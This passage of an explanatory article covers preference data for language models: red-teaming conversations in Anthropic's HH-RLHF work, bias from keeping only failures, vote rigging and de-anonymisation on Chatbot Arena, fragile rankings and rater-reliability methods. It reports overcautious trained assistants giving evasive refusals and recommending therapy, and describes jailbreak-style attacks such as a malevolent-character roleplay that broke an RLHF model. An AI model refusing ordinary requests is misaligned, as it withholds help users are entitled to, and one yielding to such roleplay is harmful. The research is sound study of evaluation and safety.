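which is a lead of 42 Elo points. If the chatbot gives the same verdict when it sees a pair again, repeated questions will make these raters look more reliable than honest ones. Asking raters to justify their choices in writing may not expose them either, since the chatbot can write the justification too.

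## Raters asked to make the model fail

Some raters pick the worse answer because their instructions tell them to. In adversarial rating, people write prompts or choose answers in order to expose a model's failures. Developers often call this work red teaming. It can involve three separate acts:

- writing prompts that are meant to make the model fail
- choosing the worse of two answers, so that the conversation continues from it
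- keeping only the cases in which the model failed

Using hostile prompts changes which cases raters judge. Asking raters to choose the worse answer reverses what a click means, and keeping only failures discards the successes needed to calculate a failure rate. A project can do any one of these without the others.

### Anthropic's two tasks

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the comparisons in its HH-RLHF dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two answers at each turn, and the conversation continued from the one they chose.

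In the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice or help with a piece of writing and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke harmful answers, for example by asking for help planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful one. The researchers mostly let workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

Helpful conversations therefore tended to improve as they went on, while hostile ones got worse. Bai and colleagues had workers choose the more harmful answer in hostile conversations so that they could fully trick and exploit the model. In early trials, workers had to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the least harmful answer, which some found confusing and often got wrong.

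### One click, two meanings

Before training, someone has to decide which answer in each pair the reward model should score higher. Let c be the answer the worker clicked on and u the other one, and let t be 1 in the helpfulness task and -1 in the harmlessness task. The usual reward-model loss then becomes

-log σ(t × (r(x, c) - r(x, u)))

Training raises the score of the clicked answer relative to the other when t is 1, and lowers it when t is -1. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), the companion paper on the hostile conversations, describes this reversal, in which workers click on the more harmful answer and the trained model gives more harmful answers a lower score.

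A log of clicks is therefore ambiguous unless it also records the instruction raters were given. Anthropic collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. If a developer lost the task labels and read every click as "better", 27% of the comparisons would teach the reward model to favour harmful responses. The other 73% would not correct this because they concern different prompts, so the reward model could learn to favour good advice on both recipes and bank robbery.

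The instruction also matters for describing the raters. When HH-RLHF's labels count against an answer that goes along with an illegal request, Movva and colleagues describe this as the annotators' preference. But if the label comes from the harmlessness task, the annotator actually clicked on that answer. The label records a judgment about which answer was more harmful, and says nothing about which one the annotator would have liked to receive. (A dishonest voter may also click on the worse answer, but a red teamer who does so is following the rules.)

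Even when every label is correctly oriented, the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets conflict. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on only one of them did much worse than chance on the other. A model trained only to reward compliance will usually pick the compliant answer to a request for a robbery plan. Reward models trained on a mixture learned to reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the largest did so best. Giving the harmlessness data ten times as much weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest.

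Dai, Pan and colleagues propose Safe RLHF, a training method that separates people's preferences about helpfulness from their preferences about harmlessness, partly to avoid confusing crowdworkers.

### What the model failed to learn

Earlier in Anthropic's project, many of the trained assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had emphasized harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little. A reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on a hostile prompt, and is easy for a model to learn.

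A better reply would explain what is wrong with the request and perhaps try to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues call a model that does this a "hostage negotiator". They write that their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like beyond the first turn, because the data showed only what to avoid.

Suppose the model offers two replies, half a robbery plan and a thoughtful refusal. The worker picks the plan, and training correctly scores the refusal higher. But the conversation continues from the plan, so the data contain no example of how the model should respond when the user argues with the refusal.

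The team partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning step. They advised others to continue conversations from the better answer, and planned to have workers choose the best possible response. Anthropic's later paper *Constitutional AI* aimed to eliminate evasive replies and encourage the model to explain its objections.

When conversations continue from the better answer, attackers explore fewer of the model's worst failures. A developer could instead use the attacker's click only to choose where the conversation goes, and have someone else judge the answers afterwards. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers. He notes that using two people is impractical in long conversations, which have to continue in real time. Judging the answers afterwards would avoid that problem,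 although the developer would have to pay for a second reading.

### Less harmful is not harmless

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the answers that the harmlessness data treat as preferred. They read 4,200 of these conversations, a random tenth of the set they studied, and sorted them into three groups:

| Group | Share | What the preferred answer did |
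|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Failed to perform, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Gave harmful content, but less harmful than the alternative |

The researchers did the sorting themselves, and other people might sort differently. But even a generous reading would leave few examples of the replies Bai and colleagues wanted.

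How much damage this does depends on the training method. A model trained by comparing pairs of answers can still learn which of two bad answers is worse. But many developers first fine-tune a model to imitate the preferred answers, as Chehbouni and colleagues did in their experiments, and this teaches it to reproduce the harmful ones along with the good. Both methods can also reward a failed answer, such as a string of punctuation, when the alternative is a racist joke.

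Workers writing the hostile prompts had no definition of harm, so some asked about violent crimes and others asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset doesn't grade severity, so these prompts count equally. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" also appear more often in the harmlessness prompts than in the helpfulness prompts. A model can learn from this to be wary of harmless questions that mention Muslims, even if every label is correct. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small language models on versions of the data and report that the data can make models more overcautious for some demographic groups than for others.

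### Keeping only the failures

Suppose models A and B each fail on 5% of fresh prompts. A researcher tries 1,000 prompts on model A and keeps the 50 on which it fails. A's failure rate on this set is 100%. If B fails on 15 of the 50, its rate is 30%, and it looks much safer than A. But B also fails on 35 of the 950 prompts that the researcher discarded. If the researcher had used B to choose the prompts, A would have looked safer.

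B's failure rate on the kept prompts is

P(B fails | A fails) = P(both fail) / P(A fails)

B's failure rate on the kept set measures how far its weaknesses overlap with A's. If the two models fail independently, the rate is 5%, and if they always fail on the same prompts, it is 100%. A much worse model can therefore score better than A. If B failed on 20% of fresh prompts, independently of A, it would fail on only 20% of the kept set, while A failed on all of it.

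Asking A for new answers to the same prompts may lower its 100% failure rate, because chatbots do not always answer a prompt the same way. The comparison with B would still be unfair, since the researcher chose the prompts to target A's weaknesses rather than B's.

Filtering for a model's failures also concentrates marking errors. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the answer key is wrong for 20 of them, and a model answers 95% of the questions correctly. It makes 49 real errors on the 980 sound questions, and 19 of its correct answers on the other 20 are marked wrong. Of these 68 apparent failures, 28% are on faulty questions, which make up only 2% of the original test.

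### Experiments with a model in the loop

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured these effects on older language tasks in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used an algorithm to remove questions that are easy for a chosen model, applying it to four tests with 18 different models. On one test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, while guessing would score about 33%.

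The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. When the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model nearly always fell several places, and none rose. Some of the overall changes in ranking may be due to chance, because small differences decide the order when every model scores close to guessing, but chance would not explain such consistent drops for models tested with a filter from the same pretrained model.

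Stronger filters also left more questions on which the human annotators had disagreed. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

In model-in-the-loop collection, people write questions while a model answers them, and they try to find ones it gets wrong. Phang and colleagues tested models on ANLI, a dataset that other researchers built this way in three rounds. The last two rounds used a model called RoBERTa-Large. Most models scored no better than guessing on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly worse than guessing. Phang and colleagues had trained their own copy of it on different data, so the disadvantage extended beyond the exact model the writers had faced. They caution that they had too few such datasets to draw strong conclusions, and they advise against measuring a dataset's difficulty with the same model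 used to collect it.

How often writers fool a model depends on the writers as well as the model. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), a small team fooled the model with 45 of its 100 questions, including all 4 on science but only 6 of 16 on history. The team recommends practice runs so that writers can find a model's weaknesses. If practice works, the success rate will rise even though the model hasn't changed.

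Adversarial questions are easier to defend as training data than as a test. For *Beat the AI* (2020), researchers collected 12,000 reading questions against each of three progressively stronger models. Training on questions written against the weaker models still helped models answer harder questions, so the data kept some value after better models arrived.

In *Models in the Loop* (2021), writers earned a bonus for questions the model got wrong but could also submit questions it answered correctly. Compared with training on ordinary questions, training on theirs improved performance on adversarial tests and slightly reduced it on standard tests. Mixing in ordinary questions may limit that loss.

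### Faults that ordinary use would miss

The main argument for adversarial rating is that random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 100,000 ordinary conversations. Raters who read 10,000 ordinary conversations have less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and they would need to read about 300,000 for a 95% chance. Yet a product with 10 million conversations a day would produce about 100 such answers daily, and an attacker who suspects the weakness may find it in a few tries.

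People who want to misuse a model also choose their prompts deliberately. If the target cases are attacks, ordinary prompts are the unrepresentative sample.

Ganguli and colleagues found that showing a model 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation made no discernible difference when people attacked it. Their team had previously reported that such examples made a model less toxic on a fixed set of test prompts. The researchers suggest that those prompts may have been less adversarial than a live conversation.

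One harmful transcript can prove that a fault exists if someone competent has judged it, but judging it can be difficult. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether a worker who asked for bomb-making instructions could tell if the answer would work. They also had three reviewers rate how successful 1,000 of the attacks were. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to success or failure.

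### How often, and which model

Ganguli and colleagues kept the failed attacks as well as the successful ones. Their 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts and rated about 35% of them as successful. That rate applies to those attackers under those conditions and doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would get a harmful answer.

It is not a failure rate per answer either. An attacker who chats for four turns sees eight answers. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, 34% of conversations would contain at least one harmful answer.

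Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a template, asking the model for an insulting term for one group after another. About 50 people supplied roughly 80% of the attacks, so a count of attack types partly reflects what those people found quick to write.

Raw counts of harmful transcripts would also be a misleading way to compare the models. Nearly 46% of the attacks targeted a single model, because the researchers needed training data from it. That model could rank worst merely because people attacked it most.

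Adversarial rating can still support a fair comparison if every model faces the same kind of attack. Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random, did not tell them which model they had, and compared rates instead of counts. By the workers' own ratings, the hardest system to break was one that generated 16 answers and showed the two that a preference model scored as least harmful. But the researchers thought it tended to stay harmless by being evasive. The result ranks the systems by resistance to these attackers, and a developer would need separate ratings of helpfulness to decide which was better overall.

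According to the preference model's scores, larger models trained with RLHF were harder to make fail, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The scores are weaker evidence than they look, because RLHF had trained those models to get high scores from the same kind of preference model.

A lack of successful attacks doesn't show that a model is safe. The crowdworkers never tried to make the models write malicious code, although the training data included Python. The researchers themselves broke the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, a type of attack that does not appear in the data they released.

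## Dishonest votes and fragile rankings

Vote rigging means casting dishonest votes to move a chosen model up or down a ranking. The rigger decides which model should win regardless of the answers, so the vote carries no information about their quality, and relabelling it can't recover any. By contrast, a red teamer told to click on the more harmful answer still compares the two, so a developer who knows the instruction can reverse the click and learn from it. A visitor to Arena can also probe models in good faith, for instance by asking both a trick question and voting for the one that handles it better.

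Careless votes pull models' scores closer together, while rigged votes move one model's score in a chosen direction. Suppose a model has 20,000 votes and wins half of them. About 590 dishonest votes in its favour raise its win rate to 51.4%, a gain of 10 Elo points. If it has only 2,000 votes, 59 have the same effect. A newly added model's score can therefore be easy to distort even on a leaderboard with tens of millions of votes. The margin of error around the score accounts only for chance, so it doesn't reveal the distortion.

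### Breaking anonymity

Arena's main protection is that voters don't know which models they are judging. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the site has revealed the names don't count towards the rankings.

Two teams showed in January 2025 that this anonymity could be broken. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, identified the model behind an answer with more than 95% accuracy. They then simulated dishonest voting on an offline copy of the leaderboard and found that roughly a thousand votes could move a high-ranked model by a place or two, and a few thousand could move it further.

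Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) also found the ranking open to manipulation in their own offline simulation on about 1.7 million past votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* reports that "hundreds of" votes can be enough, but this applies to models in the middle of the table, not the leader.

Neither team cast dishonest votes on the real site, and both had warned Arena in the summer or autumn of 2024. Arena said in the first paper that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. That is some reassurance, but Arena could have missed successful rigging because it would look much like ordinary voting.

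### Making dishonest votes expensive

Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that no defence can stop a wealthy attacker who hires many people to vote. They aim instead to raise the cost, which they break down as

cost = (N/m) × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + (cost of preparation)

where N is the number of actions the attacker needs and m is the number each account can take. The site pairs models at random, so an attacker has to start many more conversations than the votes they want to cast. If an attack takes 50,000 conversations and each account can hold 50, the attacker needs 1,000 accounts.

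Each defence changes one part of this sum. Requiring a login makes accounts more expensive, rate limits reduce m, and bot checks raise the cost of each action. The researchers estimated that an attack would cost a few hundred dollars without defences. Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and was adding logins and another bot check.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues point out that requiring logins may also change how honest people use the site. If some visitors leave rather than register, this defence against dishonest votes also changes who votes on Arena.

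Another defence looks for accounts with an unusual voting record. For each account, the site calculates

T = -2 × Σ ln P(x_i)

where P(x_i) is the probability that an ordinary voter would make the account's i-th choice. A high T means an improbable record. The site then simulates many honest voters and flags the account if fewer than 1% of them have a T at least as high.

A test with a 1% threshold can flag mostly honest people when dishonest voters are rare. Suppose 100,000 honest voters and 100 dishonest ones use the site, and the test catches every dishonest one. It also flags about 1,000 honest voters, who make up 91% of the flagged accounts. Honest people with unusual tastes are especially likely to be flagged. More elaborate models that estimate each rater's honesty have the same problem.

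The test also misses dishonest voters whose other votes follow the public ranking. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest publishing a ranking with small random errors, so that anyone who copies it stands out. Larger errors expose more dishonest voters but make the published ranking less accurate.

### What vote filtering leaves unsolved

A person with many accounts may cast too few votes from each for such a test to work. Min and colleagues therefore tried filtering individual votes. Their filter discards a vote if the losing model's chance of winning, estimated from past scores, was above a set limit. With the limit at 90%, the most effective rigging strategies still raised models by nine or ten places. Lowering it to 70% reduced the gain to six or seven places.

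The filter is weakest among the top models, where people care most about the ranking. A 70% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 147 Elo points. In the mid-2025 Arena example, only 63 points separated the top model from the tenth, so the filter would discard no votes between top-ten models.

The filter would also discard honest votes when one model is better than the other. Suppose A really beats B 75% of the time. The filter removes every vote for B, including votes from people who got a better answer from B, so A appears to win 100% of the time. The filter therefore keeps the ranking stable partly by removing votes that contradict it.

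Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, covers how the company lists, tests and samples models but describes no defences against vote rigging. An earlier version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, listed Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many, as a concern and announced plans for statistical methods and optional logins. Keeping the details secret may make the defences harder to evade, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well they work.

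Arena can correct a bias more easily when its data record the cause. When Arena corrected for the left-side bias in May 2026, it also corrected for the advantage a model had when the earlier replies in the chat came from the same company's models. The data include which company made each model, but not whether a voter was honest.

### Two votes out of 57,477

A few votes can also decide a ranking when nobody is cheating. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues at MIT and IBM (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. This confirms that the leader changes, though a smaller set might have the same effect.

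| Ranking | Votes or games | Removed to change the leader | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, the top two models were both versions of GPT-4. In two votes, the second-ranked version had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those two votes moved it into first place.

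The simplest explanation is that the leaders were almost tied. Suppose A beats B in 501 of 1,000 votes. Removing three of A's wins leaves B ahead by 499 to 498. If A had won 600 votes, it would take 201 removals. When A's win rate is p, the share of votes that has to go is about

2p - 1

or 0.2% in the first case and 20% in the second. Having 100,000 votes instead of 1,000 would not change these percentages, because they depend on how close the models are.

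Upsets have extra influence in a full leaderboard. A vote's effect on a model's score is proportional to the difference between the result and the model's predicted probability of winning. That difference is 0.5 when the model loses to an equal opponent and 0.95 when it loses to one it should beat 95% of the time.

An AI judge, GPT-5.1, assessed the two removed votes as atypical. Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters may have misclicked or not paid attention. But even when votes are honest, a model with a 95% chance of winning each battle should still lose about 50 of every 1,000, and deleting only those losses would inflate its score.

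The NBA result is good evidence that rankings can be fragile without bad raters, since basketball scores don't depend on anyone's taste. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also compares only six models, and they found that rankings are more robust when scores are further apart, so the comparison doesn't show how much the experts contributed to its robustness.

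Removing the most influential votes is also a much harsher test than removing votes at random. When the researchers removed a random 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes, about 575, the top-ranked model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed the same in 97% of trials.

Arena also publishes ranks that allow for uncertainty, in which a model ranks below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. These ranks are more stable, but a model whose interval barely overlaps the leader's can still lose its share of first place after a small change. Under this rule, removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena.

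When first place is fragile, the votes can't show which of the two leaders is better. The whole table isn't arbitrary, though, because reversing a 100-point lead takes many more votes.

### When developers choose which score to publish

Developers can also raise their scores by choosing which results to publish, even if every vote is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. The paper's conference abstract describes one provider that tested 27 variants and then made only one model public, which ranked second. Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena, and they disclose this.

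This error comes from publishing the highest of several noisy scores. It differs from the selection of raters because the same people may vote on every variant. Suppose a developer tests 50 equally good variants with 1,000 votes each. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest score would average about 25 points too high.

The Cohere researchers tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

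The two sides disagree more about the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates variants that differ in quality and reports inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread of quality arbitrarily. Arena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades to zero as new votes arrive.

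A simple calculation supports Arena on the part of the gain that comes from chance. If n_0 is the number of votes used to choose the variant and n_1 the number collected afterwards, the remaining error is roughly

(initial error) × n_0/(n_0 + n_1)

After 2,000 fresh votes, the 25-point error in the example falls to about 8 points. Fresh votes reduce the error because they played no part in choosing the variant. They would not correct the bias from an unrepresentative group of voters.

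Fresh votes also don't remove a real difference between variants. The Cohere researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. If voters really prefer the second, its advantage will last. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, but the variant voters like best may be the one that benefits most from their biases, such as a taste for long or enthusiastic answers.

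Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 to Arena that was different from the one it released to the public. The votes for that version may all have been honest, but they did not measure the public model. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the submitted version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena said it would add the public version and tighten its policies.

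Private testing also gives developers data they can use for training. The Cohere researchers found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that an AI model judges that test, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

In its reply, Arena promised to label some scores provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. By April 2026, Arena had a broader rule. It marks any privately tested model's score as preliminary after release until the model has "enough fresh votes", but doesn't say how many that is. Developers can still test several variants and withdraw those they don't want to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had called for Arena to publish every variant's score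 and limit private testing, for instance to three variants at a time.

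## Estimating each rater's reliability

The test for dishonest accounts compares a person's votes with the choices an ordinary voter would probably make. Similar comparisons can show how reliable honest raters are, since they also vary in care and skill. The simplest methods compare raters' answers with known correct answers, and more complex ones estimate the correct answers and the raters' reliability together.

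### Gold questions

Gold questions are items with known correct answers that an organiser mixes into the work to test the rater. Suppose each rater answers ten gold questions with two options each. Someone who clicks at random has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting all ten right, but a careful rater who is right 95% of the time gets a perfect score only 60% of the time. If the organiser allows one mistake, 91% of careful raters pass, along with 1% of those who click at random.

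Gold questions are harder to find for preferences than for facts, because reasonable people can prefer different answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) that a good gold question has a nearly certain answer and looks like the rest of the work. A pair of long, competent answers to "What is the history of the bed?" fails as a gold question because a careful rater could choose either.

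To find suitable questions, they run a reward model on the unlabelled pairs and pick those with predicted preferences closest to 0% or 100%. When they took the most extreme tenth of pairs by this measure, the model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of them on most of the six preference datasets tested. They suggest that human experts then check the selection.

They tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific, who each judged which answer was safer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Half the participants saw gold questions that looked ordinary, and the other half saw the same two with an added instruction to select a particular answer. In one of the two, the instruction was to select the harmful answer, so a participant who missed it and correctly picked the safer answer would fail.

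| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other questions, people who passed | Accuracy on other questions, people who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Ordinary-looking gold questions separated the two groups by 11 points, compared with 7 for the instructed ones. But only 45 people saw each kind, and accuracy is based on seven other questions per person, so chance could easily explain the four-point difference. Those seven questions had fairly clear answers, so the result doesn't show whether people who pass gold questions are better at close comparisons.

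### Pay tied to gold questions

Everyone in the experiment could earn a bonus of half the base payment by answering both gold questions correctly, so there was no comparison group to show whether the bonus made people more careful. Two questions are also a weak test, because someone who clicks at random has a 25% chance of passing. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, partly because raters can exploit a small set.

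They also analyse such bonuses mathematically, as does Liu, Wang and colleagues' *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025). In both models, the company sets the terms and the rater then decides how much effort to put in. The company can't observe this effort directly, so it bases pay on the results of its checks. It can pay a fixed bonus to everyone who passes a threshold, or make pay rise steadily with the share of checks passed.

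With a fixed bonus, a rater who is almost certain to pass has a reason to ease off. The rater saves effort on every item and gives up only a small chance of the bonus. As the number of checks grows, the test becomes more precise, but the rater can also aim closer to the threshold. The company's loss, compared with a world in which it could observe effort, therefore shrinks slowly:

loss with a fixed bonus ∝ 1/√(n log n)

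loss with proportional pay ∝ 1/n

where n is the number of checks. Raising n from 100 to 400 cuts the loss by about 56% with a fixed bonus and by 75% with proportional pay. These formulas say how fast the loss falls, not how large it is, and they assume that raters respond to pay as the model predicts. Liu, Cai and colleagues note that proportional pay gives the company less control over the level of effort, since there is no standard that a rater has to meet.

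### Agreement with experts

When there are no certain answers, an organiser can compare a rater's choices with an expert's. Liu, Wang and colleagues model a rater who judges a fraction η of items carefully and clicks at random on the rest. The rater and the expert then agree with probability

(1 + cη)/2

where c measures how clear the choices are. If p is the probability that a careful rater prefers the first answer, and p_e is the probability that the expert does, c is the average of 4(p - ½)(p_e - ½).

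Suppose careful raters and the expert each have a 95% chance of choosing the better answer in a pair. Then c is 0.81. A rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items agrees 82.4% of the time. About 110 checks are enough to tell these two raters apart, with a 10% risk of mistaking either one for the other. If careful raters and the expert each have only a 70% chance of choosing the better answer, c falls to 0.16 and the agreement rates are 58% and 56.4%. The same test then needs about 6,300 checks.

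For three real preference datasets, Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that an expert would need to check about 100 to 500 items per rater to reduce errors to a reasonable level. This is a best case because it assumes the test can use the true probability of each preference. A company that checked a few hundred of each rater's 1,000 weekly judgments might do better to pay the experts to rate the answers instead, but it would then have to decide how to assess the experts. Liu, Wang and colleagues prefer to ask each rater some questions more than once, which needs no expert but measures only consistency.

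### Agreement among raters

Comparing raters with each other removes the need for an expert, but some agreement happens by chance. If two raters each call 90% of answers acceptable without reading them, they will agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

α = 1 - (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

Raters who always agree get an alpha of 1, but the two who don't read the answers get about 0, despite their 82% agreement.

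*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) compares two ways of rating German-to-English translations. Sixteen students scored translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others chose the better translation in each pair. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.23 for scores and 0.24 for choices. Alpha for scores rose to 0.51 when the researchers kept only the eight scorers who were most consistent on repeated items and adjusted for how each person used the scale. They chose the cut-off after seeing the data, so a new group of students might show a smaller gain.

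Alpha can't show why raters disagree. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, eight clinicians scored five possible answers to each of a set of psychiatric questions. For the questions meant to have several reasonable answers, alphas ranged from slightly below 0 to 0.8. The researchers kept every question because removing those with low agreement might have removed the ambiguity they wanted to record.

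### Dawid and Skene's procedure

A majority vote uses agreement but gives everyone equal weight. Suppose three raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and they vote A, B and B. If both answers were equally likely to be correct before the vote, and the raters make errors independently, the probability of these votes is

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is correct

0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is correct

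The odds are 4 to 1 for A, even though the majority chose B. Each rater's vote multiplies the odds of the answer they chose by accuracy/(1 - accuracy), which is 9 for the best rater and 1.5 for each of the others, so the odds for A are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4. It would take six raters with 60% accuracy to outvote the best one.

This calculation needs the raters' accuracies, which an organiser usually doesn't know. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved the problem for medical records, where several people may record the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. Their procedure alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the raters' error rates:

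1. Make a first guess at each answer from the share of votes. An item with votes A, B and B starts with a one-third probability of A and two-thirds of B.
2. Treat these probabilities as partial answers, and use them to estimate each rater's error rates and how common each answer is.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters with lower estimated error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

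Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". Suppose the three raters vote on a very large number of items. After the first round, their estimated accuracies are 72%, 70% and 70%, because the vote shares give little weight to the best rater's answer when only that rater is right. After ten rounds, the estimates are 76%, 64% and 64%. Within another round or two, the verdict on items with votes A, B and B changes from B to A. The estimates take hundreds of rounds to come close to 90%, 60% and 60%.

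The procedure works because the rates at which pairs of raters agree contain information about each rater. With two equally common answers and independent errors, two raters with accuracies a and b agree with probability

(1 + (2a - 1)(2b - 1))/2

The best rater therefore agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while the other two agree with each other 52% of the time. Three agreement rates are enough to find three accuracies, as long as we assume that the raters are usually right. (Raters with accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would agree equally often.)

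The full method estimates a table of errors for each rater rather than a single accuracy. The table gives the probability of each response for each true answer. It can show, for instance, that a rater nearly always recognises when the left-hand answer is better but often misses when the right-hand one is. The method can then give more weight to that rater's votes for the right-hand answer.

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that every item has one correct answer. This assumption is reasonable when raters judge whether a statement is false, but harder to defend when they give preferences. Dev, who wants the reasons behind the rule about cooked rice, would look inaccurate if most raters preferred a two-sentence answer.

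### Reliability in the Bradley-Terry model

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, brought rater reliability into the Bradley-Terry model. Their method, known as Crowd-BT, gives each rater k a number h_k between 0 and 1:

P(k prefers i to j) = h_k F(s_i - s_j) + (1 - h_k) F(s_j - s_i)

where F is the logistic function and s is an item's score. If i would win 64% of the time in the ordinary model, the prediction depends on the rater as follows:

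| h_k | Type of rater | Chance of preferring i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | 64% |
| 0.8 | Mostly reliable | 58% |
| 0.5 | Random | 50% |
| 0 | Reversed | 36% |

A random rater's votes carry no information about the scores. A reversed rater is as informative as a reliable one, because the model can invert each vote. Ratings from someone who thought the task was to click on the worse answer could therefore still be used.

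Another approach multiplies the difference between scores by a slope for each rater. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* does this for its clinicians and also adds an offset for each. A low slope means a rater doesn't separate the options sharply. The slope and the coin-flip model used by Liu, Wang and colleagues describe different kinds of unreliability. Suppose a fully reliable rater would choose the better answer 98% of the time in an easy pair and 62% in a close one. Halving the slope lowers these figures to 88% and 56%, while flipping a coin on half the items lowers them to 74% and 56%. Easy gold questions are therefore better at catching raters who click at random than those who struggle with fine distinctions.

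### A Bayesian method for noisy raters

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a method called BBQ. It assumes that rater r makes an informed choice with probability q_r and otherwise flips a coin:

P(r prefers i to j) = q_r y_ij + (1 - q_r)/2

Here y_ij is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability that i beats j, λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), where λ is e raised to the power of the score. Since q can't fall below 0, the worst rater the model allows is a random one. Some raters in the paper's data disagreed with the final ranking more than half the time. BBQ can ignore these raters' votes but, unlike Crowd-BT, can't reverse them.

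Like Dawid and Skene's procedure, BBQ alternates between two kinds of estimate. It first calculates the probability that each vote was an informed choice. For a vote by r for i over j, this is

γ = q_r y_ij / (q_r y_ij + (1 - q_r)/2)

If q is 0.8 and i is a 95% favourite, a vote for i has a γ of 0.88 and a vote for j has a γ of 0.29. BBQ then updates each rater's quality and each item's score, with γ as the weight of each vote:

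new q_r = (sum of γ over r's votes + 9)/(number of r's votes + 10)

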